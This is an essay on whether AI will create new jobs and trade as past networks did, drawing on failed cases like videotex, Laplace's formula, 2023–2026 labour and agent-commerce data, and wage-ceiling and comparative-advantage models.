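Videotex, one of the forgotten cases, sent pages of text and pictures over a telephone line to a television or computer at home. In June 1981 *Business Week* reported that hundreds of companies were planning a "giant home information industry". The newspaper group Knight-Ridder opened its service, Viewtron, in October 1983. When the company announced two and a half years later that it would close Viewtron, the service had more than 20,000 subscribers and 139 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay* reported that the company had lost $50 million on it.

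A rival service, Gateway, offered news, shopping, banking and email. Its managing editor recalls in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994) that roughly 60 per cent of subscribers left each month. Gateway tied up the telephone, and some customers paid more than $50 a month. It closed in 1986. The web later succeeded with much the same services, so videotex could count either as a failed network or as an early attempt at a successful one. The choice changes how many past networks count as failures, and the historical record isn't enough to decide it.

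Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is a better comparison for AI than videotex, which never reached many homes. AI already has a vast number of users, and Alexa also spread widely but still produced little work. Amazon sold millions of Alexa devices and let outside developers write apps for them, called skills. The Star's *Amazon to stop paying developers to create apps for Alexa* (2024) reports that there were more than 160,000 skills, but many users rarely tried anything more complicated than music and trivia. Amazon started paying the makers of popular skills in 2017 and stopped in June 2024. A person familiar with the matter said these developers' apps generally earned Amazon little. Google removed outside voice apps from its own assistant in 2022.

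Other unforeseen work appeared quickly and did not last. In the online game Axie Infinity, players earned tokens they could sell for money. Some people in the Philippines played for a living and gave a manager a share of their earnings. One player told TIME that he kept about $29 a week. As more people joined, they produced more tokens and each token lost value. By November 2021 these players earned less than the Philippine minimum wage on average. The tokens eventually fell 99 per cent from their peak, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

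The game was not unusual. In *NFT Games*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 12 games that let players trade digital items for money, using records up to mid-2023. In nine of them, the players who traded lost money on average. The study measured gains and losses from trading, so it is weak evidence of how much people earned just by playing.

### Six cases that may be only three

The six successes an optimist might list (steam power, the telegraph, the telephone, electricity, the internet and app stores) are connected, so they don't count as six separate experiments. Early telegraph lines ran beside steam railways. The telephone grew out of attempts to improve the telegraph, many homes first reached the internet over a telephone line, and app stores sell over the internet.

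Most of the evidence also comes from Britain and the United States while their populations and incomes were growing, which would have created many jobs even without any particular network. Because the six cases have so much in common, they are weaker evidence than six independent cases would be, and they may not be representative.

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have an even smaller sample. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing lessons from a single case and from historical records that may be biased.

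### How much can six successes prove?

An eighteenth-century formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough answer. If a trial has succeeded s times out of n, the chance that it will succeed next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Six successes in six cases therefore give a chance of (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 87.5 per cent.

The formula assumes that each case has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before seeing any cases we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of six successes in a row is p⁶ and the chance of seven is p⁷. Averaged over all values of p, these come to 1/7 and 1/8. The chance of a seventh success after six is therefore 1/8 divided by 1/7, which is 7/8.

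The result depends on which cases are counted. If videotex and voice apps count as failures, six of the eight cases are successes, and the formula gives 70 per cent. If the six successes amount to only three independent ones, and there are no failures, it gives 80 per cent.

Doubt about whether AI belongs in the same reference class matters more. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it does, and that the chance of new work is 87.5 per cent if it does and 50 per cent if it does not. The overall chance of new work is then 0.5 × 87.5 + 0.5 × 50, or about 69 per cent. The table gives the results for different numbers of past cases, all of them successes.

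| Independent past cases | AI certainly belongs with them | Half chance that it belongs | One chance in ten that it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 per cent | 65 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 6 | 87.5 per cent | 69 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 100 | 99 per cent | 75 per cent | 55 per cent |

If there is a half chance that AI belongs with the past cases, even an endless run of past successes could not raise the forecast above 75 per cent, because more cases would not settle whether AI belongs with them. This limit assumes a 50 per cent chance of success if AI is different, which is also only a guess. If that chance were 10 per cent, six past successes would give a forecast of about 49 per cent.

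Laplace used his formula to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that the chance was far greater for someone who understood why the sun rises. Similarly, we would learn more about AI from a good explanation of why new work appeared in the past than from the number of times it did.

### Does AI belong with the others?

The strongest reason to doubt that past cases apply to AI is that earlier technologies left most of the thinking to people. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and colleagues, argues that machines first replaced human backs, eyes and hands, and have now begun to replace brains. On this view, people are left with the brainwork that computers can't yet do, and "our smiles".

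Machines have taken over some kinds of thinking before. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations, and machines took over those calculations decades ago without ending paid work. An optimist can therefore argue that AI continues a process people have already survived. But electronic computers took over narrow tasks that someone had to define for them. AI that could also learn most new tasks would remove the distinction between the work it takes over and the work it leaves to people.

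*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a similar set of cases, in which people feared that new tools would weaken the mind. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the telephone. The paper concludes that these false alarms are informative but do not prove that the present one is false, because AI may differ in kind from earlier tools. This position is reasonable for jobs too, though it leaves open how much weight past cases should get.

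Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, gives past cases a good deal of weight. He lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a true break with the past because societies eventually adapted to each. He allows a small chance that AI will be an exception. But such a record can mislead. His own list credits the Industrial Revolution with breaking the limits on growth that had held until then. A similar list drawn up in 1700 would have contained no example of lasting economic growth, and anyone who relied on it would not have foreseen the largest economic change in history.

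### What people assume about history

People can agree on the past and still disagree about whether it applies to AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that debates about the future of AI depend more on such beliefs about history than on technical facts. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt that AI will do so. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but expect slower progress, while strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

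According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in this debate has to take a position on three matters, even if only by assumption:

- whether a machine can be intelligent, and whether we could tell;
- how far ahead it makes sense to forecast;
- whether technical progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis show how the same data can support opposite conclusions. Both accept that single technologies grow quickly and then level off. Kurzweil thinks each new technology takes over from the last, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating, while Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. Both approaches have produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 Modis suggested that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended an accelerating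 trend and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, since they must show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will keep following the same pattern, and that progress will stay exponential. That is more than a claim about paid work requires. An employer can replace a clerk with software without knowing whether it is intelligent, and software that did most jobs cheaply enough would transform paid work even if progress then stopped. The hopeful argument about jobs also assumes that history will keep following the same pattern, so it needs defending too.

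### Jobs that nobody can name

Optimists often point out that nobody in 1910 could have named the jobs of today. This is a good answer to someone who says that no new jobs will come because he can't think of any, but it isn't evidence that they will come.

People's failure to name the jobs AI might create hardly changes the probability that it will bring plenty of new work, because they would probably fail either way. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how small the change is. Imagine 200 equally likely futures, 100 in which AI brings plenty of new work for people and 100 in which it does not. Naming future jobs is hard, so suppose that people today fail to do it in 95 of the futures with new work. In the futures without it there is almost nothing to name, so suppose they fail in 99. If all we know is that people have failed, we must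 be in one of these 194 futures, 95 of which have new work. The probability of new work has therefore fallen only from 50 to 49 per cent.

The figures of 95 and 99 are invented, and 95 may be too high. People did foresee some of the work that earlier networks brought, including the jobs of telephone operator and telegraph code compiler. If people failed to foresee new work in only 60 of the 100 futures that had it, their failure would lower the chance of new work from 50 to about 38 per cent. This evidence therefore counts less against an optimist who says that nobody ever foresees new jobs than against one who admits that some people did.

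Even close observers of technology miss uses that seem obvious later. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), Mokyr recalls buying his first IBM personal computer in the early 1980s. He found it a convenient word processor and never thought he would use it to watch films or talk to his cousins.

### Which lessons carry over

A comparison between technologies is more useful if it names the property they share. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, ask where a technology acts, on what principle it works and by what technical means. The telegraph, for example, brought short factual reports to newspapers, but in commodity markets it changed how people traded.

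Qadri and colleagues also distinguish between consequences that follow from the technology itself and those that depend on people's choices. A printing press could make thousands of identical copies wherever anyone used it, but it helped split the Catholic Church only because people translated religious texts into everyday languages and local princes protected the reformers. Qadri and colleagues write about knowledge and culture, and they accept that people may disagree about which group a consequence belongs in.

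The same distinction helps with trade and jobs. The speed of the cable led merchants to sell cotton while it was still at sea. Bucket shops also depended on who could get live prices, and companies sold those far more freely in the United States than in London.

The lesson most likely to carry over to AI is that easier coordination creates new trade. If software makes it easier to find a supplier, compare offers and check that a stranger is honest, people should buy more from strangers, as they did on eBay. This would hold even if AI agents did all the negotiating. The lesson that builders predict poorly how others will use their inventions should also carry over, because it depends on how many people can experiment with a technology.

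Past cases are a poor guide to how quickly AI will have its effects. Cotton prices in Liverpool and New York drew closer as soon as the Atlantic cable opened, but factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild first. We can't tell from either case how much reorganisation AI will need.

Job numbers from past cases are no easier to apply to a new one, because they depend on how much of the work still needs a person, as the change to dial telephones showed. Pay also depended on things outside the technology, such as the end of mass immigration in the 1920s or whether a court ruled that drivers were working while they waited.

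### The case for keeping precedent

Ignoring precedent altogether would leave only theories that nobody has tested on anything like AI. In a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson defended using earlier jumps in the economic growth rate to forecast the effects of advanced AI. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected that anyone who puts such different events in one category already has a theory of what caused them, and should state it. Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and that people always use ideas from old cases to make sense of new ones. He preferred ideas that economists had tested for decades.

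Hanson has a point, because predictions about machines and work that went against the record have often been wrong. Mokyr and colleagues similarly argue that if a thinker as brilliant as Ricardo could be wrong about machinery, modern economists should be careful about announcing the end of work. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to the optimists as well. Anyone who groups steam engines with app stores has decided that their differences don't matter, and needs to explain why.

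Each past case can be used to test part of a theory, instead of being counted for or against new work. The arrival of dial telephones tested whether employers find other work for young people when machines take over an entry-level job, and in most cities they did. The Depression showed that employers are less likely to do so when sales are collapsing. No past case tests what employers do when a machine can learn the next job as quickly as a person can.

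## What new work and trade has AI brought so far?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by December 2026 economists had about four years of evidence on how modern AI affects work and trade. Four years after Apple's App Store opened, it had barely begun to create unplanned jobs, and the boom in delivery work was still eight years away.

Official statistics take even longer to register new work, as the late entry of "web developer" showed. The latest census index that Autor and colleagues used is older than ChatGPT. Jobs that come from new technologies are hard to capture in standard labour data, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* (September 2026).

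Job advertisements, payroll records and companies' staff lists give quicker evidence. But they cover only some employers, and several of the companies that publish them sell AI.

### New job titles

Pave, a company that sells pay data to employers, tracks how many firms in its data employ at least one person with a new AI job title. An AI transformation lead works out where a company could usefully apply AI and manages the change. A chatbot visibility specialist tries to get a company's products into chatbots' answers, much as search engine optimisers try to raise websites in search results. An AI product manager decides what a product that uses AI should do. The table gives Pave's figures, as reported in Mediabistro's *AI is inventing new jobs. We've seen this before*.

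| Title | Share of firms with at least one | Pay compared with similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI transformation lead | 2.0 per cent in January 2026, from almost none three years earlier | 30.2 per cent more than business operations staff |
| Chatbot visibility specialist | 0.2 per cent in early 2026, from 0.1 per cent in October 2025 | About 6 per cent less than digital marketers |
| AI product manager | 2.4 per cent in early 2026, from 0.8 per cent in early 2024 | 25.6 per cent more than other product managers |

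The share of workers who hold these jobs is much smaller than the share of firms that have them. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 firms each employ one AI transformation lead, and every firm has 500 workers. Then 2 per cent of firms have a lead, but only 0.004 per cent of workers do the job.

"AI product manager" is the title least certain to describe new work. The share of firms using it reached 1.1 per cent in 2023, then slipped before rising again. Pave suggests that some managers added "AI" to an old title, and the label may disappear once all product managers work with AI.

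Some software companies place engineers with customers to get AI working in the customers' systems. Monthly advertisements for these "forward deployed engineers" rose by more than 800 per cent between January and September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026). Without a starting number, we can't tell whether that means hundreds of new jobs or tens of thousands. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said in June 2026 that AI had created 13 new job categories there, including model evaluators, who help a firm choose between AI models. He said one reason Box needed to hire more people was that it sells AI.

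Companies also pay data annotators to label examples and grade a model's answers. By September 2026, LinkedIn had reported that advertisements for a group of jobs including annotators, model engineers and heads of AI had roughly doubled since 2023–24, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026), which summarises research by *The Economist*. This figure does not show how many annotators there are, and advertisements probably miss many of them because companies often hire them as contractors through online platforms.

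Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, has made the broadest estimate. Tech Times UK reports that he put AI-specific roles at about 1 per cent of American professional jobs, or about a million. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply 100 million professional jobs in a country with only about 162 million workers of all kinds. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, cite a November 2026 report by the institute and the group RAISE US that put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million. One per cent of that would be about 320,000. Levanon may have used a broader definition of professional work, but the number of AI-specific jobs could well be a few hundred thousand rather than a million.

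### Building the data centres

AI's best-documented job gains come from building the data centres that run it. In October 2026 American companies were spending a record $105.2 billion a year on data-centre construction, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). *The Economist* estimated in September that employment in five data-centre industries had grown by about 320,000 more than its trend since 2023. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in December that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022 compared with the trend in construction generally, according to Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026). The two estimates probably include many of the same people, so they can't be added together.

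Most of this is additional work in existing occupations, such as electrician and equipment installer, and it often pays well. According to Tech Times UK, the job site Indeed found that data-centre installation and maintenance jobs paid about 40 per cent more than comparable jobs elsewhere.

Construction jobs last only while companies keep building. Suppose a country builds ten data centres a year, and each takes 1,000 people one year to build and 100 people to run. Construction provides 10,000 jobs from the first year, and after ten years the finished centres provide another 10,000. If building then stops, the permanent staff stay, but 10,000 builders need other work.

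Available estimates do not clearly separate jobs that will end with the building boom from those that will outlast it. LinkedIn estimated that nearly half a million American data-centre jobs were created between 2023 and 2025, but Tech Times UK does not give the share that will last. Telecommunications companies built far more optical fibre in the 1990s than they could profit from, so a record rate of building is not a reliable sign of lasting demand.

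### More software, but not more use

AI has raised output most clearly in software, so software is a good place to look for new trade. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how much each produced afterwards.

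Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types, raised the number of saved code changes by about 40 per cent. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer raised the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. The fairer comparison is therefore between the 30 per cent increase in releases and the 140 per cent increase in code changes.

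People still had to review the code, test it and decide whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues measured how easily AI's output could replace this human effort and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

A simplified example shows how much an elasticity of 0.25 limits the gains. Let A be AI's output and H be human effort, both starting at 1 and counting equally, so that the amount of finished software is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If people work as much as before, doubling AI's output raises the amount of finished software by 21 per cent, and a tenfold increase raises it by 26 per cent. Beyond that, more output from AI adds almost nothing until people do more or AI takes over their part.

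The researchers also measured use of the new software. The number of new apps rose sharply after mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly in Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge, an older download site. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

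Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them. They also could not observe software that firms write for their own use, where some of the new code may be most useful. Even so, app stores make apps easy to sell, and making many more of them did not lead people to use more.

### How AI agents buy things

An AI shopping agent takes an instruction such as "find me running shoes for under $100", compares offers and, if the user allows it, pays. Payment is the difficult part because the shop needs to know that a real customer approved the purchase, and the customer does not want to give software unlimited use of a card.

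The payment company Stripe has a digital wallet, Link, that creates a single-use card number when a user's AI agent buys something, so a thief who copied the number could not use it again. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users of ChatGPT buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat. ChatGPT sends the seller the order and limited permission to charge the customer, and the seller takes the payment and ships the goods.

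A protocol called x402 lets AI agents pay websites. When an agent requests something, such as a page of data, the site replies with a price. The agent's wallet pays in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar, and the site sends the data. Card companies typically charge American sellers a fixed fee of around 30 cents for each online payment, which makes cards impractical for a 5-cent purchase.

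The table shows AI agents' trade in late 2026, using figures from COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, a Turkish article about agents' small share of sales. Accertify and Forter protect shops from fraud, and Allium analyses blockchain payments.

| Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers studied by Accertify where agents placed orders | 55 per cent | Black Friday period, 2026 |
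| Agents' share of all purchases from those retailers | Well under 1 per cent | Black Friday period, 2026 |
| Agent orders in Forter's network | Up 115-fold in a year | Thanksgiving to the Sunday after, 2026 |
| Average order in Forter's network | $221 by agents, $98 by people | Thanksgiving to the Sunday after, 2026 |
| Agent payments on blockchains, counted by Allium | 68.3 million, worth $3.7 million | July to September 2026 |

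Only the retail orders amount to a noticeable trade, and they are still a tiny part of online shopping. The blockchain payments were numerous but averaged about 5 cents, and we can't tell from their number how many came from paying customers and how many from developers testing their software. Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday alone, more than 3,500 times the total value of these payments over three months.

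The 115-fold rise mostly reflects how few orders agents placed a year earlier. Between the previous Friday and Black Friday, agents' spending through Link rose by 95 per cent, while all American online retail spending rose by about 245 per cent, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. If Link is typical, agents' share of online spending fell by more than two-fifths between the two Fridays.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, published a much larger forecast. It expected AI to influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide between 24 and 30 November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). This includes sales where AI only recommended a product, and Salesforce used market assumptions to extend its data to the whole industry. Like the sales that Apple's economists called "facilitated", many of these purchases would probably have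 happened without AI. Salesforce also found that one in five shoppers began their search in an AI tool, but only about 8 per cent had ever let an agent buy for them, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

AI agents can also hire people through RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026, where people list their skills and rates for errands an agent can't do itself, such as collecting a parcel. Posting a profile is free and may never lead to a booking, so a long list of profiles is not evidence of much paid work.

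### Closed or open networks of agents

Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Economy* (2025) that AI's largest effect on trade will come from making it easier for buyers and sellers to communicate. Someone who wants a new tax adviser may stay with the old one to avoid explaining their finances again. A personal AI agent could explain them to a hundred advisers' agents at once. The buyer would then have more choice, and advisers would have to compete harder.

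Few agents could do this in 2025. Retailers' own agents answered questions about one shop, which the user still had to visit. General-purpose agents mostly clicked through websites as a person would, so they could request only what the sites' forms allowed. A caterer's website might have only a contact form, however detailed the agent's request. Salesforce expected a third of retailers to have shopping agents on their own sites in the last week of November 2026, which suggests that single-shop agents were still common.

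Even if agents can understand one another, they may not be allowed to communicate. Rothschild and colleagues describe two ways the market could develop. In closed "agentic walled gardens", a few companies would supply the assistants and decide which sellers' agents they may deal with, much as the companies that run app stores decide which apps to carry. In an open "web of agents", any agent could contact any other, much as any browser can open any website now.

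A closed network could screen out fraud and compensate users when an agent makes a mistake, but its owner could also charge sellers high fees and keep rivals out. An open network would leave more room for small sellers and odd new products, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards and on ways to find trustworthy agents.

Middlemen would probably survive in both. If agents negotiated directly, marketplaces would have less need to put every seller's offer into the same format, but people would still want someone to suggest good hotels, check sellers and settle disputes. Managers told Bailey and Bakos something similar about the early internet. But in an open network an assistant could switch between middlemen very easily, so they would find it harder to make large profits.

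Advertising depends more on which kind of network wins. Sellers advertise today because shoppers can look at only a few products. An assistant can look at millions, so its method of ranking them matters more than the shopper's attention. In a closed network, or an open one with a dominant search service, the company that controls the ranking would probably sell high places in it. Otherwise, Rothschild and colleagues expect reliable customer feedback to become the scarce resource, and sellers to compete for early users who provide it. The new chatbot visibility specialists might then buy places in a ranking or try to earn good reviews.

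New products could also appear. An assistant that knows what its user has read could ask a newspaper for only the new parts of a story and pay a few cents for them. Rothschild and colleagues expect such payments under either arrangement, but they expect an open network to produce more new combinations of products, because any two agents could work together. The 5-cent payments on blockchains are the first sign of this, though so far there is little money in them.

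Rothschild and colleagues all worked at Microsoft, which they list among the companies well placed to build a closed network. They do not predict which kind of network will win, and there is little early evidence. Meta's Muse assistant placed 53 per cent of the agent orders in Forter's data for November 2026, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Such concentration would make a closed network easier to build, but it does not prove that one exists, since an assistant with most of the market could still buy from any shop.

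### The missing white-collar jobs

*The Economist* compared about a million new American jobs linked to AI with some 200,000 layoffs since mid-2023 that it attributed to AI. But firms can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, and layoff counts don't include those cuts.

The report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers, according to Irwin and Brown.

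The researchers named AI only as a possible cause. Interest rates had also risen, and firms that overhired during the pandemic had reason to hire fewer people afterwards. The size of the gap also depends on whether the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, and the Cleveland Fed's tests of job projections showed how often such trends change.

Subtracting the million new jobs from the 1.5 million missing ones would be a mistake, because the institute's count of 31.9 million already includes the white-collar jobs that AI created. Most data-centre construction jobs are not white-collar, so they don't affect the gap.

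By December 2026 Freedom Bunker was quoting Goldman Sachs on weaker job growth and higher unemployment in industries that used more AI, with the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. AI may have reduced hiring, or firms in struggling industries may have turned to AI to save money.

Other figures from the autumn of 2026 looked better. In October job openings reached their highest rate since May 2024, and finance and professional services, two fields where AI could do much of the work, led the rise (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

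Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak, because many older Americans are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, yet unemployment did not rise. More than a quarter of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least six months, the highest share since 2021, and LinkedIn's measure of hiring was 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, according to Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026).

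### Young workers

The strongest evidence of a loss concerns people who have just started work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records from ADP for 3.5 to 5 million American employees. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and compared the more exposed with the less exposed.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. The number in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others. By July 2025, the relative fall was 15 per cent.

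Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. Employment was level or rising in occupations where people use it mainly to help with tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remained when they left out technology firms or accounted for remote work. The evidence against is that the gap shrank when they accounted for workers' education, that some of the difference between occupations appeared before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

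Other researchers disagree about how much AI had to do with it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that Lambert and Schindler found the apparent effect considerably weaker in some settings once they accounted for remote work, and that Fairlie and Wu found no distinct drop in junior hiring after language models arrived. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports Iscenko and Millet's finding that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. However, advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, and AI may make it easier for employers to post jobs they don't intend to fill.

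Young women who started work after dial telephones arrived were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts. Young workers seem to have done less well so far since AI arrived. Across all occupations, the ADP sample had about 2 per cent fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 than in November 2022, while every older age group had grown.

But the sample is poorly suited to finding out where young people went instead. It underrepresents restaurants and shops, and it follows only firms that were in the data throughout. A graduate who became a waiter, or joined a company founded in 2024, might not appear in it.

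## Would the pattern hold if AI can do the new work too?

The telegraph, the internet and app stores each did part of a job and left the rest to people. Merchants still decided how much cotton to ship, couriers delivered what people ordered online, and drivers carried passengers they found through apps. Much of the unforeseen work was in the parts these technologies could not do.

AI that could do most paid work might leave no part of the new work for people. It could compile code books, report share prices and optimise websites, and with good enough robots it could pack parcels and drive cars. New tasks might appear as often as before, but if machines took over each one immediately, the labour share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would not recover from automation. This objection is consistent with the whole historical record, so more historical cases can't answer it.

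### Horses had a good record too

In 1900, a forecaster relying on precedent would have been too hopeful about horses. Railways and the telegraph had taken over long journeys and urgent messages, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States had risen about sixfold since 1840, to more than 21 million. Trains brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them the last few miles. Then lorries and tractors took over hauling and ploughing as well, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained.

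Leontief's comparison of workers with farm horses is about cost as much as ability. A horse could plough as much in 1950 as in 1900, but a tractor did the work for less than the cost of the horse's feed and stable. Horses could still do plenty of work, but it no longer paid for their keep.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied to Leontief in a 2015 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argued that some demand for human work will survive because people want contact with other people, and that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. Others reply that people can learn far more kinds of work than horses can. That versatility helped workers recover from earlier machines, but transformative AI would remove the advantage.

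The point about ownership and votes is stronger. People could live well after machines took their work if they owned enough of the machines, or if governments taxed the owners and shared out the money, though neither would create new work.

### A ceiling on pay

An employer who can get the same work from AI will not keep paying a person more than the AI costs. If AI needs h hours of computing to do what a person does in an hour, and each hour of computing costs r, the person's hourly wage can't stay above h × r. If computing costs $2 an hour and AI needs 20 hours of it, that limit is $40. If AI improves until it needs only a quarter of an hour, the limit falls to $0.50, even though the worker is as productive as before.

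The formula sets an upper limit on the wage but does not predict it. Pay can be well below the limit if many people compete for the same work. The limit applies only if the AI's work is as good as the person's and employers are free to switch.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared the cost of using people and AI to make a small language model train faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same job. The best model gave better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and some models never did.

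Stronger models have come out since that test, so $3,300 is probably out of date. But the test shows that, within a single occupation, h is low for easy improvements and high for difficult ones. Pay can therefore hold up for people who do the difficult ones while it falls for everyone else.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

An example with invented numbers shows how far comparative advantage, which Mokyr and colleagues thought would keep people useful, would protect their pay.

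| | Pages translated per hour | Contracts drafted per hour | Pages given up to draft one contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| AI, using one hour of computing | 40 | 20 | 2 |

For example, AI might be 4 times as fast as a person at translating and 20 times as fast at drafting contracts. If there is too little computing to do all the work that customers want, AI should draft the contracts and the person should translate, because the person gives up less drafting for each page translated than AI does. If the person translates 10 pages an hour, each hour of translating frees a quarter of an hour of computing for contracts.

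An hour of the person's translating is worth at most what the AI's quarter-hour of computing would cost. If computing costs $2 an hour, that limit is $0.50. If computing is so scarce that it costs $100 an hour, the limit is $25. Comparative advantage gives the person the translating job in both cases, but the limit on their pay is 50 times higher in the second.

Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common metaphor in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that such an AI would still gain from trading with us, since doing small jobs itself would take time away from bigger ones. The argument is correct, but how much it helps workers depends on how expensive computing stays. If computing were scarce and very productive, its owners would pay people to do small jobs and free up computing for bigger ones. But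 high prices would also encourage companies to build more data centres, which would tend to bring prices back down.

A wage of $0.50 would not necessarily mean poverty, because many prices would fall too. At $2 an hour for computing, a contract would cost 10 cents to draft. A translator could therefore buy five contracts with an hour's pay, but draft only one herself in that time. She would struggle to afford things that more computing does not make plentiful, especially land. If companies wanted the same land for data centres and power stations, her rent might rise while her pay fell. Horses had a similar problem when tractors replaced them, because farmers could use the fields that had grown their oats to grow food for sale.

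### Restrepo's economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), who developed the race model with Acemoglu, works out what the ceiling implies for a whole economy. His two main assumptions are that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, including physical work through machines it controls, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. He does not assume that automating everything is worth the cost.

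Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, and his examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. It can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and, he suggests, academic economics.

In this economy, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people grew food, the amount of food would depend on the number of farmers, while the output of everything else rose with computing power. Food would become so expensive that farming with computers would be profitable, even if they were worse at it than at anything else. Specialisation by comparative advantage breaks down because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce does not, so essential work can't be left entirely to people.

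People might go on working beside computers, or do supplementary work on their own. Either way, the ceiling limits their pay. If hotel staff earned more than it cost to automate their work, hotels would automate it. Total pay therefore levels off while output grows as fast as computing power. In the table's example, everyone's work together saves enough computing to produce 100 units of output.

| Output from computing | Output from people, which is also their total pay | Total output | Labour share |
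|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 per cent |
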